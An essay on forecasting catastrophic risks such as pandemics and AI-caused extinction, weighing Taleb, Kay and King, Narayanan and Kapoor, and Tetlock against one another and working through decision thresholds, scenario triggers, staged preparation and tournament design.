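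Forecasting tournaments usually ask whether something will happen, such as whether a pandemic will kill more than a million people. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, object that this probability reveals little about how much harm to expect. If $P_x$ is the chance that deaths exceed $x$, the expected deaths from pandemics above a threshold $K$ are

$$K\,P_K+\int_K^\infty P_x\,dx$$

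A forecaster who puts the chance of a pandemic killing more than a million people at 10% has supplied only the first term, 100,000 deaths. The second term depends on how much rarer larger pandemics are. It adds 50,000 deaths if a toll above ten million is a thousand times less likely than one above a million, and a million deaths if it is only about thirteen times less likely.

Taleb and colleagues think that pandemics and wars are even more extreme, which makes the expected number of deaths infinite under this formula. Real deaths can't exceed the world's population, but the average still depends almost entirely on the rare worst cases. A yes-or-no question about whether a million people will die doesn't distinguish those cases from milder ones.

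The economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, use the term "radical uncertainty" for matters on which neither past records nor a reliable theory can supply a probability. In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay argues that making up numbers doesn't help, even if they are used to run thousands of simulations. Their book, published in March 2020, warned readers to expect an epidemic caused by a virus that did not yet exist. But Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how likely an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 had been. The alternative is to choose a plan that is good enough in many circumstances, keep spare capacity, and build systems in separate parts so that one can fail without bringing down the rest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks reduced their spare capacity by returning "surplus" capital to shareholders.

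Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument about AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction rest only on personal judgment, because there are no comparable past events and no reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a government must properly justify restricting people's freedom, and that a guess that the risk is 10% is not enough.

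They also argue that you can't tell from track records who overestimates tiny risks. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster states the true probability of every event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

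These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. A direct test would need far fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, about three should happen. If none does, that is good evidence of overestimation, because a calibrated forecaster would see this only 5% of the time. But the 300 events would have to be ordinary rare events, and someone who overestimates those may not overestimate the chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they say that human extinction from AI is too unlike anything on which forecasters have a record.

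People who reject the probabilities still disagree about what to do. Taleb and colleagues think uncertainty about a ruinous risk is a reason to act early, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off before take-off. Narayanan and Kapoor think uncertainty is a reason not to restrict AI development, and recommend policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that the risk could also be high, so policies should help on balance in that case too. The objection is fair, especially because Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast with no track record behind it, that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction.

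### The case for keeping the numbers

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to Taleb, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) point out that nobody can prepare for every danger. People can imagine almost any technology causing a catastrophe, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. If a government acted on every such story, anyone could block anything by telling a frightening enough story. Taleb and colleagues accept that some warnings are frivolous, and limit their advice to dangers that spread and multiply, such as contagious diseases. But separating serious warnings from frivolous ones still requires some judgment of how likely the dangers are.

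Similarly, the Dutch can't build dykes high enough for every conceivable flood, so they have to estimate how rare each water level is and decide how high to build. Kay's advice to keep spare capacity also leaves open how much to keep. A hospital with 500 spare beds can handle a worse emergency than one with 50, and the choice between them depends on how likely planners think that emergency is.

UnHerd's *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020), a review of Kay and King's book, recommends keeping the models but giving them wide margins of error and room for the unknown. *Value of Precision* found that converting numerical forecasts into the equivalent of phrases such as "likely" consistently made them less accurate. Accuracy also fell at longer horizons, although few of the tournament questions looked more than a year ahead.

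Tetlock and colleagues also separate accuracy from caution. Forecasters try to tell real threats from false ones, while policymakers decide how readily to raise the alarm. The table gives the share of harmless cases in which each group would raise a false alarm, using hypothetical curves loosely based on tournament results:

| Real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
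|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Forecasting skill helps least when a policymaker insists on catching almost every threat. To catch 99% of real threats, even superforecasters would have to raise the alarm in nine out of ten harmless cases. This partly supports Taleb, since people who put avoiding ruin above almost everything else would gain little from better forecasters. These figures also come from questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues expect their methods to help less as events get rarer, and say nobody knows how rare events must be before the methods stop being worthwhile.

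### When a rough forecast is enough

Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. It usually wouldn't. If preparing for a disaster costs $1 for every $10 of losses it would prevent, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of the disaster is above 10%, so both estimates lead to the same decision.

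| Forecast | Cost of preparing | Expected loss without preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |

The difference between a 2% and a 20% chance matters more for deciding whether to prepare than the difference between 20% and 50%, even though it is smaller (18 points rather than 30). Someone who thinks the chance is 20% or 50% should prepare, while someone who thinks it is 2% should not.

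Moving a forecast from 15% to 17% changes the decision only if the threshold lies between those figures, and even then the stakes are small. If preparing cost 1.6, it would appear to waste 0.1 at 15% and save 0.1 at 17%. Tetlock and colleagues give a more important example, asking what a prudent US president would have done differently if intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019 had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. That increase would change the decision on every precaution with a threshold between 1% and 10%.

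It therefore makes sense to work out the threshold before arguing about the forecast. An AI risk researcher recommends this order in a comment on the blog of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, arguing that a probability of doom matters only when it affects particular decisions. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the median AI expert gave 12%. Both should support a precaution with a threshold of 1% and reject one with a threshold of 20%. Their disagreement matters only for precautions with thresholds between 2.13% and 12%.

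The calculation assumes that preparation prevents the whole loss and that people agree on how large the loss would be. If preparation prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 20%. Underestimating the loss by a factor of ten distorts the decision as much as underestimating the probability by the same factor, so Taleb's point about the size of disasters still applies. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, the threshold falls to almost zero, and even the tiniest probability justifies any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

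### Scenarios and triggers

Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND review, recommends preparing for AGI the same way. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and RAND's researchers directed and checked it.) A forecast of AGI by 2030 then helps planners describe a future they should be ready for, without relying on that date. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method developed by the RAND Forecasting Initiative and Metaculus, connects such scenarios to questions that forecasters can answer. It concentrates on the forces that matter most to a policy and are most uncertain, because forecasts of those are the most valuable.

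Taleb distrusts scenarios too. In an interview quoted in *Taleb on the Limitations of Risk Management* (Schneier, 2008), he argues that people overestimate the probability of the scenarios they examine and neglect the others. He compares this to the Maginot Line, France's fortifications against a German invasion. One of Schneier's readers objects that the line did its job, and that the Germans came through the Ardennes forest, where the French had thought such an attack impossible. If anything, this version illustrates Taleb's concern better, because the attack came in a way the French had dismissed.

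Detailed scenarios can also sound more likely than they are. If a story about the arrival of AGI needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only an 11% chance.

The RAND review recommends that planners agree on triggers for reconsidering their plans, so that they don't cling to one scenario. Its examples are AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far away. But the review warns against tying triggers to a fixed response. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy, and people often dispute what a milestone means once AI has reached it.

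The drawback of this caution is that a government free to reinterpret each trigger can always explain it away. One compromise would be to commit in advance to a public review within a fixed time after a trigger is met, while leaving the review's conclusion open.

Policymakers can also wait for different evidence before adopting different policies. The review recommends basing security measures on the first demonstration of a dangerous ability, basing help for workers on job losses that have already occurred, and continuing to fund research whatever the forecasts. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, 2025) lists measures that people with opposite forecasts can support, including independent audits of AI companies, government capacity to track AI progress, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. Relatively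 little would be lost by taking these measures if the danger turns out to be small. Agreement is harder on restricting AI development, which could sacrifice far more, including inventions that can't be counted because they would never be made.

### Preparations that take years

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. A measure that takes three years to put in place must rest on a forecast at least three years ahead, even if the government would rather wait for evidence. If an AI ability doubles every $d$ months and the response takes $\tau$ months, then to be ready by the time AI reaches level $L$, the government has to start at

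$$L\times 2^{-\tau/d}$$

Suppose the aim is to be ready before AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person a working year, or 2,000 hours. With the two doubling times that METR has estimated, the government would have to start when AI could complete tasks of these lengths:

| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 hours | 610 hours |
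| 3 years | 2 hours | 57 hours |

The best public models reached about 27 hours in November 2026. At the slower rate, there is still time for measures that take one year or three years. At the faster rate, there is still time for a one-year measure, but work on a three-year measure needed to start before 2026. Governments that use triggers therefore still need to forecast how fast AI will improve.

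Preparing in stages makes decisions depend less on the long-term forecast. The RAND review recommends building better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes early, because they need years of legislative and administrative work, and expanding them if people start to lose jobs. In the earlier example, suppose the groundwork costs 0.2 now and the remaining 0.8 is needed only if a reliable warning appears. If the chance of disaster is $p$, the expected cost is $0.2+0.8p$ and the expected saving is $10p$. The groundwork is then worthwhile if $p$ is above about 2.2%, compared with 10% for the full measure. Someone who puts the chance at 2% should firmly reject the full measure but would find the groundwork almost worthwhile. Staged preparation works only if the warning comes in time; otherwise the disaster happens anyway and the groundwork is wasted.

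### Better questions about AI

Since nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI, the RAND review recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Forecasters would get results soon enough to learn from them, and organisers could find out which kinds of forecaster do best on AI. But easily scored milestones may have little to do with what people care about. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour milestone forecasts, cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the chance at 96%, but the test consists of graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that exam results can even show whether AI will replace workers. They suggest forecasting AI's effects on jobs or military spending, which matter more but are harder to define.

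AI models can also reach near-top scores on a test before a forecasting question about it settles. When researchers released the MMLU exam questions in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts scored about 90%. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Once most models score near the top, we learn little about how capable AI will be from a forecast of the best score. Organisers can choose a settlement date before scores are likely to reach the maximum, but this rules out long-term questions. They can instead use a measure with no maximum, such as revenue or METR's time horizons, but that measure can still change before the question settles, as METR's did when it added longer tasks.

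The RAND review also recommends asking for forecasts under different policies, so that officials can see what difference each would make. This would also make warnings easier to judge, because each question would state what people are assumed to do. In June 2020, Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, warned that infections could reach 100,000 a day. Taleb and colleagues argue that nobody should score this as a forecast, because it described what could happen if people didn't act.

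But nobody can score the forecasts for the policy that a government rejects. Conditional questions can also mislead, because governments tend to act when things already look bad. Suppose a law would halve the risk of a disaster in any circumstances:

| Circumstances | Chance | Chance that the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 20% | 90% | 10% | 20% |
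| Calm | 80% | 10% | 1% | 2% |

A perfectly accurate forecaster would put the risk at about 7% if the law passes and 2.5% if it doesn't. An official could easily but wrongly conclude that the law nearly triples the risk. Asking about alarming and calm circumstances separately would avoid this mistake, but only if the organisers know which circumstances matter.

Organisers should also publish a baseline with every question, such as the result if the current trend continues, so that readers can tell whether forecasters add anything to it. Forecasters may copy the baseline, much as Narayanan and Kapoor worry that future participants may start from the 2022 tournament's published medians. Organisers can guard against this by collecting a first answer before they reveal the baseline. They would still have to choose which trend to use, and METR's two doubling times give very different baselines.

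Finally, organisers should put the same questions to the same people every few months. A single survey can be out of date within weeks, as LEAP's was in the spring of 2026. Asking again at 24, 12 and six months before a fixed date would show how quickly accuracy improves as the date approaches. But some people will drop out, and others may stick to their earlier answers rather than change their minds. Organisers would also need to score each horizon separately, and to remember that a hundred forecasts of one event are tested against only one outcome.
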